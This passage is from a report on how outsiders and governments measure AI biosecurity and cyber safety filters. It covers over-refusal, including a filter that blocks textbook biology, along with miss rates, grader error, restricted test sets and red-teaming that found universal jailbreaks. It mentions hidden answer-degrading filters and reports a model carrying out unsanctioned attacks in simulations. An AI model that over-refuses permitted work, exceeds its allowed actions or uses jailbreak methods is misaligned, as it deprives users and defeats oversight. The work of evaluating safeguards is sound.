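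Harmless questions can also reveal roughly where an unpublished boundary lies. When asked about benign human proteins, Anthropic's models refused 10 percent of requests to predict a protein's structure but 84 percent of requests to design an enzyme. The criteria therefore seem to depend on the task as well as the organism. Anyone can now compare this pattern with the developer's stated purpose for the filter.

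### Pathogen lists as an answer key

Every *J* in the first *J* column depends on the assumption that a good filter refuses the dual-use prompts. The tiers come from official lists, which makes them easy to reproduce, but governments drew up those lists to control who may hold an organism or how a laboratory must contain it, not to sort questions. A protein that sticks tightly to a bacterial toxin could be an antidote or part of a diagnostic test, yet a filter that blocks a request for one gets credit for a detection.

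Weidener and colleagues say that the dual-use prompts keep a legitimate research context and that only independent experts could judge whether a refusal was warranted, but no such experts labeled the prompts. The effect of the missing labels is clearest with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which refused 96 percent of the plainly harmful prompts, 17 percent of the dual-use prompts and only 3.8 percent of the benign ones. It is a poor filter if the dual-use prompts are dangerous, but close to the best in the study if they are mostly legitimate research.

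The benign label is harder to dispute, but a developer still could. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic lists molecular design among the dual-use subjects it intends to block. Under criteria like that, refusing to design an enzyme for an ordinary human protein is correct behavior, and the benchmark's "false-positive rate" measures how broad the criteria are. That is useful to know, but it can't show that the classifier is inaccurate.

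The 15 prompts in the last columns avoid most of this argument because they are much harder to defend. For the same reason, the team didn't publish them. It published only a cryptographic fingerprint of each one, so that a researcher who later gets the text through an approved channel can confirm that it is the same. Until then, readers have to trust the team's description of how harmful these prompts were, though anyone can read the benign ones.

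### Fable 5 and the textbook questions

RefusalBench appeared shortly before Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026. Around the launch, an individual tester tried a simpler version of its method on the new model and published the result as *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*. The tester took the first 15 questions in each of eight subjects from MMLU, a public collection of multiple-choice exam questions, and asked the model to answer each with only a letter.

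The filter blocked 43 of the 120 questions. It blocked all 15 in high-school biology, 11 in virology, 9 in college chemistry and 8 in college medicine, but none in mathematics, philosophy, econometrics or computer security. One blocked question was about natural selection in giraffes, and another asked how long the body takes to replenish an energy store in the muscles after hard exercise. Claude Opus 4.8 answered all 120 through the same program, so neither the questions nor the testing software can have caused the blocks.

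Fifteen questions per subject is a small sample, but 15 blocks out of 15 is strong evidence of a very high block rate. A filter that blocked less than about 82 percent of such questions would have had less than a 5 percent chance of blocking all 15. The evidence is weaker for the tester's more striking finding, that the filter blocked school biology more often than virology. If the filter blocked both subjects at the same rate, a gap this large would appear about one time in ten.

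Anthropic had said at launch that its filters triggered in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average. The probe's 36 percent is consistent with that, because half of its questions came from biology, medicine, chemistry and virology, while most sessions have nothing to do with biology. Since both figures depend on the mix of subjects, the useful part of the probe is its rates for single subjects. A biology student would have learned much more from those than from the company's average.

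The tester called the blocks a "mis-fire", but this was wrong, or at least incomplete, because Anthropic had blocked almost all biology on purpose. The probe measured the overreach well, but more exam questions would not have corrected the tester's mistake about its cause.

### What 85 percent fewer fallbacks could mean

For the narrower filter it announced in August, Anthropic rewrote the constitution with detailed exceptions for benign uses, asked experts inside and outside the company to comment, and retrained the classifier. In its own tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85 percent across its products. The new filter still blocked virology, toxicology and molecular design.

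Fallbacks can drop because a classifier tells harmless from dangerous requests more accurately, or because it lets more of both kinds through. In the invented example below, 100 of 10,000 biology requests are dangerous, and both new filters produce 85 percent fewer fallbacks than the old one.

| | Old filter | New filter, better discrimination | New filter, looser threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests blocked | 1,905 | 205 | 240 |
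| Dangerous requests blocked | 95 | 95 | 60 |
| Total fallbacks | 2,000 | 300 | 300 |
| False-positive rate | 19.2% | 2.1% | 2.4% |
| Miss rate | 5% | 5% | 40% |
| Youden's *J* | 0.76 | 0.93 | 0.58 |

A user would notice no difference between the two new filters, and an outsider testing them with harmless questions would find almost none, because their false-positive rates are nearly the same. Only their miss rates clearly differ, and measuring those requires dangerous questions.

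The August announcement gives no miss rate. Anthropic said it had verified that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" for harmful content and dual-use research, but "generally" could describe either column. Better discrimination probably explains at least part of the improvement, since Anthropic rewrote the constitution and retrained the classifier. But its diagram of the change indicates that it also reduced the safety margin, which it had earlier presented as a protection against jailbreaks. Some loss of protection would therefore be unsurprising. That loss could well be worth accepting for so large a gain in usefulness, but outsiders cannot judge whether it is without a miss rate.

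A month later, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* described the 85 percent differently, as the drop in how often the filter fired on benign requests about elementary biology and medicine. The August figure counted all biology fallbacks, including justified ones. Both can be true if nearly all the early fallbacks came from elementary questions. The later wording is the better measure of overreach, but it doesn't make up for the lack of a miss rate. In the example, blocks on harmless requests fall almost as much with the loose filter (87 percent) as with the good one (89 percent). The September announcement doesn't give a miss rate for biology either.

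Outsiders can at least check the part about harmless questions. The 120 exam questions and the program that sent them are public, so anyone can repeat the probe on a newer version. New questions would be better, because a developer could train a filter to let the published ones through, and there are plenty of other harmless biology questions. Anthropic charges for some blocked requests, including those its biology filter stops, to discourage coordinated attacks, but sending ten thousand short questions would cost only roughly $15 at Fable 5.1's price of $10 per million input tokens.

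A careful tester also has to record where and when they asked each question. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the revised biology filter reached the company's own apps and platform on August 6, with the Amazon, Google and Microsoft versions to follow, so for a while the same model had different filters depending on the seller. The filters check files, search results and stored memories as well as the user's message, so isolated exam questions may not represent ordinary use. For the related models Opus 5 and 5.5, Anthropic says it considers "account trust signals", so a tester with a new account and a hospital with an old one might get different answers to the same question.

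### When the filter leaves no trace

All these measurements depend on being able to tell that a filter has acted, which is harder when a model helps with only part of a task. Weidener and colleagues found nine models that refused fewer than half of the dual-use prompts but gave partial, hedged answers to at least a tenth of them. A count of refusals leaves out these partial answers, though a reader can usually tell that something is missing from them.

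The reader could not have measured overreach this way with Fable 5's original filter for frontier AI development, which was hidden. A tester who sent a harmless engineering question would have received a weakened answer and mistakenly recorded that the filter had let the question through.

The only way to detect such a filter from outside is to compare the quality of many answers, whereas one question is enough to show that a visible block acted. If the model normally solves 60 percent of a set of programming tasks and the weakened version solves 50 percent, a tester would need nearly 400 tasks for each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. All of those tasks would have to trigger the filter, and the tester can't know in advance which ones will. If only a tenth of them did, the gap would shrink to one percentage point and the number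 needed would rise to about 38,000 for each version. The tester would also need a version of the model known to be free of the intervention, which ordinary users didn't have.

A hidden filter also distorts other people's measurements. A researcher measuring Fable 5's skill at AI research, perhaps out of concern about its dangers, could have tested the weakened version and mistaken its score for the model's real ability.

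Users learned about the filter from Anthropic's own disclosure, which Goldman described as a paragraph buried in a 319-page system card. Anthropic deserves some credit for disclosing it, since the practice might otherwise have gone unnoticed for a long time. According to a revised version of the card, Anthropic replaced the hidden intervention with a fallback to an Opus model. The help page now lists the kinds of task affected, including distributed training infrastructure and AI chip design. Outsiders can therefore test this filter like the others, with textbook questions on those subjects.

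### Verified access for professionals

The August revision helped students and patients much more than it helped biologists. Research requests often contain nothing that shows whether they are legitimate. Anthropic's example is captopril, a medicine for high blood pressure, which scientists developed by isolating the parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A poisoner might ask similar questions, so no improvement to the classifier can fully solve this problem.

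Developers have responded by vetting users instead. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program, developed with the US government, gives approved scientists access to Claude Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 but has a biology filter adapted to professional research. Its other safeguards stay in place. OpenAI is building a similar program, the *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, for selected institutions that already have service agreements with the company. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers".

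This is a real remedy for those who get in, and a better one than letting users state their own credentials. In RefusalBench's experiment, an unverified statement that the user was a credentialed researcher did not change how Anthropic's models treated prompts about pathogens. If such statements had worked, people without credentials could have used them too.

The obvious weakness of limiting access to vetted users is that it leaves out others who need it. In September, Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organizations, though Anthropic said it was working with the government to admit others in the US and abroad. A laboratory in a country with an outbreak may need help with virology more urgently than an American drug company does, and have a much harder time proving who it is. Access can be wider, as it is in cybersecurity, where Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had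 three levels of access since October and accepts applications from customers on any paid plan, including individuals. Biology may justify more caution, given the harm a mistake could do, and even a vetted institution can employ someone with bad intentions.

Verified access also makes overreach harder to see. When the most affected users move to another version, complaints and fallbacks on the public version decrease even if the filter hasn't changed. Company statistics can also leave these users out. As of September, Anthropic counted biology among the filters with its lowest false-positive rates, but gave no figures. If the filter is meant to block virology, a virologist whose every question is blocked would add nothing to that rate. It would be more useful to know how many scientists apply for access, how many the company turns down and how long the others wait. In its September announcement,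 Anthropic said only that the first participants had enrolled.

Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on November 9, 2026, still has what Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) calls strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Organizations doing biomedical research can apply for the Mythos version through the verification program, which the company had recently expanded. RefusalBench's May results predate every Fable model, and the 120-question probe predates the August revision, so neither describes the current filter. The individual tester had to use Opus 4.8 for comparison, a different model with its own safeguards. The verification program could make a better test possible, because a scientist with access to both Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 could send each the same harmless research questions. Since the underlying model is the same, any difference in what they block would come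 from the filters.

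## Measuring misses with restricted test sets

To find out what a filter misses, a tester has to send it dangerous questions, and writing realistic ones takes specialists. When the filter lets a question through, someone also has to judge whether the answer is dangerous, which is much harder than noticing that the filter blocked a harmless question. The tester has to keep the questions secret, partly for the same reason that developers withhold precise criteria. A developer that obtained the questions could also train its filter to block those particular ones, which would raise the score without making the filter much better at catching others.

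Testers usually reach a commercial model through its developer's servers, so they can't keep their questions completely secret from the developer. The developer could later find every question in its logs, and the testers mostly have to trust it not to look.

### How SecureBio built and ran BioTIER

In July 2026 the biosecurity research organization SecureBio published results from a restricted test set. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) describes 542 prompts in three risk sets and recommends who should get answers to the prompts in each set.

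| Risk set | Prompts | Who should get an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | 249 | Nobody, except specially vetted researchers who test safeguards |
| Biomedical dual-use research of concern | 149 | Verified scientists with institutional oversight |
| Related Biology | 144 | Everyone |

A model open to the public should therefore refuse 398 of the prompts and answer 144. Fifteen specialists in fields such as virology and biosecurity, all with doctorates, wrote the prompts by hand. Each prompt went through three rounds of expert review and needed consensus approval. The prompts vary in tone, length and apparent expertise, so a filter can't do well just by reacting to alarming words. Ten of the 24 harmless topics, such as the history and diplomacy of biological weapons, are deliberately close to the boundary.

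Between April and June 2026, the team sent each prompt ten times to 52 models from ten developers. A refusal notice from the service itself counted as a refusal. Otherwise, three small language models voted on whether the answer contained what the user had asked for. On the 398 prompts that should have been refused, measured miss rates ranged from 3.6 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 94.4 percent for DeepSeek-V3.1. No open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) refused even half of these prompts. Sonnet 4.6 also answered the smallest share of harmless prompts, 76.3 percent, while most models answered more than 98 percent. Most of the harmless prompts it refused were on topics close to the boundary.

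The 398 prompts include 149 that SecureBio would answer for the right person. A developer that chose to block only the other 249 would score 63 percent, even with a perfect filter. Some of the middle scores may therefore reflect narrower criteria rather than a filter that misses what it was meant to block, and the combined score can't distinguish the two.

The test also uses only single messages, without jailbreaks or other languages, so a determined attacker would probably get more answers. On the other hand, an answer counts as a miss even if it is wrong and useless. As with RefusalBench, the score measures the whole service. LatchBio, a biology software company, acknowledged in *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* that its own refusal tests had a similar limit, because it could not separate the classifiers' performance from that of the surrounding systems.

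### Scores that changed within weeks

On July 2 the team repeated the test on four of the models, with the same prompts and grading.

| Model | Dangerous prompts refused in May | Refused on July 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |

In May, none of Gemini's refusals came as notices from the service, but in July nearly all of them did. Google had probably put a separate filter in front of the model by then.

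Answers to harmless prompts changed by about two percentage points at most, while GPT-5.5's miss rate rose from about 33 to 48 percent. A tester who had only harmless questions would have noticed almost no change. Judging Anthropic's revised biology filter by its fallbacks has the same problem, but here the effect was measured. The result also means that a miss rate goes out of date quickly, and that a filter can get worse after its developer has published a good score.

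### Who may see the questions

SecureBio gives BioTIER on request to AI developers and to biosecurity researchers it has verified, according to its announcement, *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*. The paper separately offers its data to organizations with a track record in AI safety research. The prompts are divided into three levels by who should get answers to them from a model, but neither document sets different access rules for each level, so even the 144 harmless prompts are restricted.

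Everyone else can read the topic descriptions and nine sample prompts. A public tracker also shows how often each model refuses the dangerous prompts and how often it answers the harmless ones. SecureBio planned to update the tracker regularly as new models came out, which matters because the paper's 52 models include no Fable models.

Developers need the prompts to find and fix gaps, but they could also train on them, so Marshall and colleagues withheld some. If a model refuses the released prompts much more often than comparable withheld ones, its developer has probably trained on the released prompts, deliberately or not. This check becomes less reliable each time it is run, because each run sends the withheld prompts to the developer's servers.

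Several AI companies helped fund BioTIER's development. The team says its funders had no role in the prompts, the analysis or the writing.

### What a good score says about secret criteria

For the four top-scoring models, all versions of Claude, a single topic accounted for 42 to 45 percent of the dangerous prompts they answered. The paper calls this topic only "CA-1" because naming it would tell attackers which topic to ask about. Opus 4.8 answered 83 percent of the prompts on CA-1 and about 3 percent of the others. Of the 52 models, 36 answered every prompt on CA-1.

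Such a sharp difference suggests a problem with the criteria rather than random classifier errors. Anthropic may have overlooked the topic, or considered it and judged it less dangerous than SecureBio does. Anthropic can find out which by asking for the prompts, but outsiders can't, and they also can't judge who is right because they don't know what CA-1 is.

A high score is ambiguous too. Sonnet 4.6 refuses nearly everything that SecureBio considers dangerous and answers about three-quarters of what SecureBio considers harmless, so Anthropic's rules must be fairly similar to SecureBio's. That is useful evidence about rules that outsiders can't read, but it shows only that two groups of experts have similar criteria. If both overlooked the same danger, the test would contain no prompt about it, and the omission would not lower the filter's score.

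A different group of experts can get quite different results. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* describes a test with 61 routine research tasks and 46 fictional ones that conceal a biosecurity hazard. Across 16 combinations of model and software, refusal rates ranged from 7 to 74 percent on the routine tasks and from 1 to 62 percent on the hazardous ones. Many combinations refused routine tasks about as often as hazardous ones, or more often. Many systems therefore appear poor at telling routine work from hazards on LatchBio's test, whereas the strictest filters appear good at it on BioTIER. Both results can be correct, because the main difficulty in LatchBio's tasks is noticing the hazard, so a developer could truthfully quote whichever result was more flattering.

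### Errors in the grading

A miss rate also depends on who judges whether an answer is dangerous. Testers with tens of thousands of answers to review usually use language models to judge them, and these models make mistakes.

The research organization FAR.AI measured these mistakes in an automatic grader used to test jailbreak resistance (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*). Members of its red team labeled 600 answers by hand and judged 260 of them harmful. The grader missed 74 of those, or 28.5 percent, and wrongly flagged 10 of the other 340, or 2.9 percent. Reviewers then relabeled all 84 disputed answers without seeing the earlier verdicts. They agreed with the grader on 16 of the 74 apparent misses and 2 of the 10 apparent false alarms, which lowered its miss rate to 23.6 percent and its false-alarm rate to 2.3 percent.

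The revised figures probably overstate the grader's accuracy slightly. The reviewers rechecked only the answers on which the grader and the first labeler disagreed, so any correction could only favor the grader. The grader and the labeler were presumably both wrong on some of the 516 answers where they agreed. If they were wrong on 3 percent of those, the grader would have about 15 more errors, nearly as many as the review removed.

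Errors of this size make weak filters look better than they are and strong filters look worse. Suppose a filter lets through half of all dangerous questions. A grader with the revised error rates would report a miss rate of about 39 percent, because it fails to flag many of the harmful answers. If the true miss rate were 1 percent, the same grader would report about 3 percent, and most of the supposed misses would be false alarms. The two kinds of error cancel out at a true miss rate of about 9 percent. Below that, a ranking of the best filters may partly reflect the grader's mistakes.

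BioTIER's graders had an easier job because they only decided whether the answer contained the requested substance. They agreed unanimously on about 96 percent of answers, and the team found similar agreement between people and models. Still, the remaining 4 percent is about as large as Sonnet 4.6's whole miss rate. Refusal notices from a separate filter help here because they need no grading.

Human labels are also imperfect. A second person labeled a fifth of Timm and colleagues' sample, and the two labelers agreed well but not completely (a Cohen's kappa of 0.80, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). None of the labelers were subject specialists. For technical questions, they judged whether an answer was specific enough for an expert to check, so a detailed recipe that doesn't work would still count as harmful. Only someone who knows the correct answer can tell whether the recipe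 works, and for nuclear weapons that person needs a security clearance.

### Estimating the gaps that nobody has found

Better grading doesn't help with a topic that nobody thought to test. But two teams can estimate how many such topics remain by comparing the topics each team found.

Suppose each team searches the same filter separately for weak topics, meaning dangerous topics that the filter mostly lets through. One team finds 20 and the other finds 15, and 10 topics are on both lists. The second team found 10 of the first team's 20, so it apparently finds about half of the weak topics that exist. If its 15 topics are half of the total, the total is

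20 × 15 / 10 = 30

Together, the two lists contain 25 different topics, so about 5 have not been found. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake similarly, by marking the fish in one catch and counting how many of them turn up in a second.

With lists this short, the estimate is rough. Allowing for chance alone, the true total could be anywhere from 25 to about 36. A more serious problem is that the method assumes the teams search independently. Teams that think alike find the same topics, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low.

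For example, suppose a filter has 40 weak topics, of which 20 are obvious to anyone with the usual training and 20 are obscure. Each team finds 80 percent of the obvious ones and 10 percent of the obscure ones, or 18 in all. On average, 13 topics will be on both lists. The formula gives an estimated total of 18 × 18 / 13, or about 25. The teams have found 23 between them, so they would conclude that 2 weak topics remain, when there are 17.

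The estimate will be too high if the teams divide the subject between them, with one taking viruses and the other toxins, because their findings will overlap little. In biosecurity an estimate that is too low seems more likely, because the field is small. SecureBio developed its list of topics with the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, RAND and experts at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, among others. That surely improved the list, but it also leaves fewer experts who could search independently of it. SecureBio used language models to look for gaps in its prompts, but it checked the prompts against its own topics, which is unlikely to reveal a missing topic. Marshall and colleagues themselves warn that uniform approaches could create shared blind spots, and they recommend varied attacks and regular revision of the topics. A second team of veterinarians or customs investigators might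 find less in total than another team of virologists, but more that the first team had missed.

Even a low estimate gives a rough minimum. If the lists from two similar teams still overlap only slightly, many gaps must remain. The method also suits secret criteria, because someone trusted by both teams could compare the lists and publish only the three counts, without revealing anything about the topics.

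### Reporting hazardous results in tiers

A miss rate for each topic would be more useful than a single average, as CA-1 shows, but publishing these rates would show attackers where the filter is weakest. The industry's main proposal is to give different readers different amounts of detail.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, published in March 2025, has three tiers. The public gets the research question, the general method, the main findings and the study's limitations, along with an example question if it is safe to share. Trusted networks, such as government agencies and other developers, also get detailed methods and full descriptions of the threats. Specific vulnerabilities and private test sets go only to those who need them to make decisions, such as the developer or a national security agency. The Forum suggests that a vulnerability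 could be shared more widely once the developer has fixed it, or after a set time such as 12 months.

The tier can depend on the result. This is sensible for safety but bad for trust, because if developers publish reassuring findings and keep alarming ones private, the public record will make the filters look better than they are. A developer could avoid this by announcing before the test which totals it will publish regardless of the outcome. Some experts consulted by the Forum wanted more openness in general when a developer claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability, since outsiders need to check that claim and there is less to hide if it is true.

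McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts and produced *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a checklist of 28 criteria for what a developer should report about a test. The report should include the number of questions, the grading method, the uncertainty of the results and the safeguards that were active. It should also give an example question, with hazardous details blacked out if necessary, and state whether its difficulty is typical. If something is too dangerous to publish, the developer can show it to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and include that body's statement in the report.

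This last rule is the most useful one for secret criteria, because it lets a developer withhold a detail without asking readers to rely on its word alone. But STREAM covers tests of what a model can do with chemistry and biology, not tests of filters. It also grades only the reporting, so a careful description of a bad test can get full marks. Still, its basic items, such as the exact number of prompts, would have helped readers of Anthropic's nuclear announcement. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared later reports with the standard and recommended more transparency where reporting was still limited.

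GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* (June 2026) recommends that developers report their filters' results on shared tests for each major version of the service, rather than once per model. The reports would break down results by category of biological risk and include the false-positive rate on harmless prompts. The breakdown would expose gaps like CA-1, so developers might have to use anonymous labels, as SecureBio did, until they had fixed the gaps.

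### Publishing only hashed answers

*Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023) proposes a way to publish a test without publishing its answers. It uses a cryptographic hash function, which turns any text into a string of characters that nobody can practically turn back into the text. Experts write questions with exact answers, hash the answers, and send the questions and hashes to an auditor. The other experts answer the same questions and hash their answers the same way. The auditor keeps only the questions on which the hashes match. Because the auditor receives only hashes, even the auditor never learns the answers. Anyone can then put the published questions to a model, hash its replies and count how many match the published hashes.

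Hashing the correct answers could partly solve the problem of finding graders for a filter. A tester without a clearance could check whether an answer that slipped through was correct, and would learn the secret only if the model had already revealed it. But changing one character of an answer changes its whole hash, so the method works only for questions with a single exact answer, such as the standard name of a chemical. It can't grade the long explanations or instructions that many dangerous questions require.

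An attacker can also guess. Bricman recommends a deliberately slow hash function that takes about a minute per guess on one core of an ordinary 2023 processor. Trying 10,000 chemical names would take a week on one core, but less than two hours on a hundred. A language model could shorten the search further by suggesting the most likely names first.

The larger difficulty for safety filters is that hashmarks leave the questions readable, and a list of precise questions may be what a developer or a government is trying to protect. RefusalBench instead hashed its most harmful questions, which protects them but prevents anyone else from running that part of the test. Hashmarks also can't stop a developer from misreporting its score, though Bricman suggested that zero-knowledge proofs might one day solve that problem.

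## Government testers who may see the criteria

A tester who has read the developer's rules can tell whether a gap like CA-1 is an oversight or a decision to allow the topic, but an outsider can't. Two government bodies have had that kind of access to Anthropic's filters: the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Their staff act as cleared testers, people officially permitted to see restricted material that they need for a test. A company can grant permission to see its own filter rules, but permission to see nuclear secrets has to come from the government.

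### What the testers receive

Testers' access depends on voluntary agreements. In 2024 CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST announced that the institute planned to work closely with its British partner to give both companies feedback on possible safety improvements.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the testers could attack prototype filters before launch. They also had versions of the models with different levels of protection, from none to the full set of safeguards.

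Testers can develop an attack on an unprotected model and then adapt it to stronger defenses. A disguised request sometimes gets past a filter but produces a muddled answer, and testers can ask the unprotected model the same thing to see how much worse the muddled answer is.

Anthropic also handed over the filter's design, a record of its known weaknesses, and the detailed content policy, including specific prohibited requests and the criteria for judging answers. A tester who gets a dangerous answer can then check whether the policy forbids it, which shows whether the filter made a mistake or the policy has a gap.

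Finally, the testers could see the classifiers' scores as they worked, and Anthropic found that this helped them refine their attacks. A combination lock, though much more orderly than a filter, illustrates why such feedback helps. A lock with five dials of ten digits has 100,000 combinations, and someone who learns only whether it opens may have to try them all. If the lock clicked whenever one dial was right, they would need at most 50 tries.

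Real attackers don't see the scores, so a test with this much access makes a filter look weaker than it would be against most of them. That is acceptable when the aim is to find and fix weaknesses.

The testers found serious weaknesses both before and after launch, including more than one universal jailbreak. One weakness was in the basic design, and Anthropic restructured the filter's architecture instead of just blocking the attack. Outsiders invited by Sharma and colleagues to attack an earlier prototype had found no universal jailbreak, but that prototype was far stricter, and the government testers had more access and probably more skill. It isn't clear which difference mattered most.

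### Robustness in expert hours

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures a filter's strength by how long an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak that works about as well as having no safeguards. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers two years of testing, up to October 2025. AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards it tested, so it was more useful to compare how much work each jailbreak took.

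Of two leading systems released six months apart, one took 10 minutes of expert time to break using a publicly known weakness, while the other took more than 7 hours and a new attack. In a talk called *State of Jailbreaks*, the head of AISI's red team described a similar gap between subjects within a single model. In 2026 AISI's testers needed six hours to defeat the cybersecurity safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

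| System AISI tested | Subject | Expert time to a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Unnamed leading system | Biological misuse | 10 minutes |
| Unnamed leading system, released six months later | Biological misuse | More than 7 hours |
| Another unnamed model | Biological misuse | About 5 hours |
| The same model | Other harmful requests | About 10 minutes |
| GPT-5.5 | Cyberattacks | 6 hours |

These times are easy to understand and show differences that a miss rate on a fixed list of questions would not. But each appears to come from a single successful search, and how long a search takes depends partly on luck. If an expert has the same chance of success in every hour, the times for two equally strong filters would still differ by a factor of 40 or more about one time in 20. The improvement between the two leading systems is probably real, since the later one required a new attack, but the UK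 AI Security Institute's figure of "~40x" is very rough.

AISI attributes the differences mostly to how much work a company puts into its defenses. It found almost no relationship between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack in data from a public attack competition. It also found that, within a single category of misuse, some systems answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak, which suggests gaps in coverage.

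Hours of human work will probably become a less useful measure of how hard a filter is to break, because testers increasingly automate the search for jailbreaks. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes how the red team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) used a program to send one system thousands of prompts until it gave a dangerous answer. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated method that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. When computers do most of the searching, testers also need to report what the computing cost.

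### What "none found" means

Suppose a filter takes AISI's experts 10 hours to break on average, and takes less skilled testers 400 hours. If each group works for 40 hours with a constant chance of success per hour, the experts will fail to find a jailbreak only about 2 percent of the time, while the less skilled testers will fail about 90 percent of the time. Readers can't interpret even an honest report that no jailbreak was found unless they know who searched, for how long and with what access.

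Two tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 show the problem. FAR.AI tested four models without privileged access and published the results in July 2026. Its *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports no universal jailbreak below an estimated cost of $14,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5, while the other two models were far cheaper to break. But according to the security company Penligent's account of OpenAI's system card, AISI had found universal cybersecurity jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before launch, some within hours.

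The results are compatible. Before releasing the model, OpenAI had blocked the attacks that AISI reported, so FAR.AI faced a stronger version. AISI expected further red teaming to find similar attacks, and AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports a later one that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. FAR.AI's result is best read as a minimum price for one kind of attacker.

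Developers can search on a much larger scale. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* system card describes an automated search for universal jailbreaks that used more than 700,000 AI-chip hours. Even at an assumed $1 an hour, that would cost 50 times FAR.AI's $14,000.

Blind testing, in which testers have only what a customer has, still has advantages. Testers don't need the company's permission, so they can name and rank the models. They also face the same product as a real attacker, through ordinary accounts. This matters because OpenAI has trained GPT-6 Astra, a later model, to refuse more when a user is flagged as potentially high risk. A government team with a special account might never see that behavior. However, a blind tester whose account had been flagged might see only the model's stricter responses.

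Fixes to safeguards need testing too. After AISI broke GPT-5.5's safeguards, OpenAI updated them several times, but AISI couldn't verify how well the final version worked. A reader told only that testers had found a jailbreak and the company had responded might wrongly assume that someone had checked the fix.

### What the tests leave out

AISI counts a jailbreak as successful when it extracts answers that violate the developer's own policy. In the GPT-5.5 test, OpenAI also supplied the malicious requests, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. This is a fair way to test whether a filter enforces its criteria under attack, but it can't reveal what the developer's rules leave out, because the test is drawn from those rules.

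Testers cleared to read a content policy could also judge whether it leaves out anything serious, and publish that judgment without quoting the policy. Anthropic wrote that CAISI and AISI had challenged its assumptions and pointed out where its threat models might need more evidence, so the agencies seem to have given such advice privately. Anthropic's account includes no judgment from either agency on the policy's coverage.

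The account also omits how often the filter blocks content it should allow. A developer can make a filter harder to break simply by blocking more, so the hours experts need to break it, like a detection rate, are more informative when reported with a false-positive rate. Government testers who have the content policy would be well placed to measure both the hours and the false-positive rate, because they could tell mistaken blocks from intended ones.

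### What the public learns from these tests

In September 2025, both agencies issued short statements about their work with Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST's statement and the UK AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* both referred readers to the companies' blog posts for details. The main public account of these government tests therefore came from the companies whose products were tested. Anthropic was fairly frank about what went wrong, but it did not report miss rates, hours spent testing, or the number of weaknesses found.

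The original US agreements did not provide for public transparency on testing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

AISI publishes considerably more. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* says officials released the results to build trust and improve public understanding. But AISI did not name the systems in its safeguard comparisons, explaining that it wanted to show trends rather than compare developers. A hospital choosing between AI services would learn that one leading system's safeguards were broken in 10 minutes, but not which system it was. Withholding the name makes sense until the company fixes the weakness, but much less sense afterward.

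The agency does name models in other work. In July 2026 it and CAISI published a joint assessment of the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and in September it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations. Both reports concern what a model can do or tends to do, which is easier to publish than a weakness in a filter that is still in use.

### A classified test of what models can do

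The US government has since gone much further in keeping its standards secret. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order covers models' capabilities, not filters, but it raises the same question of how the public can trust a judgment based on secret criteria.

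Trump ordered agencies to develop, within 60 days, a classified process for measuring AI models' cybersecurity capabilities and to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides which models qualify. Under a voluntary framework, developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", whom the government helps choose. The order expressly does not authorize a mandatory license.

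The Congressional Research Service warned that the arrangement could leave gaps if major developers declined to take part, if agencies defined covered models too narrowly, or if the review was too short to find the risks. Because the threshold is classified, outsiders can't check whether the definition is too narrow.

The agencies met their deadline, but the White House did not publish the framework. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the framework itself was unclassified, although the benchmarks and thresholds were classified. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, so some of the companies most likely to be affected knew at least roughly what was in it.

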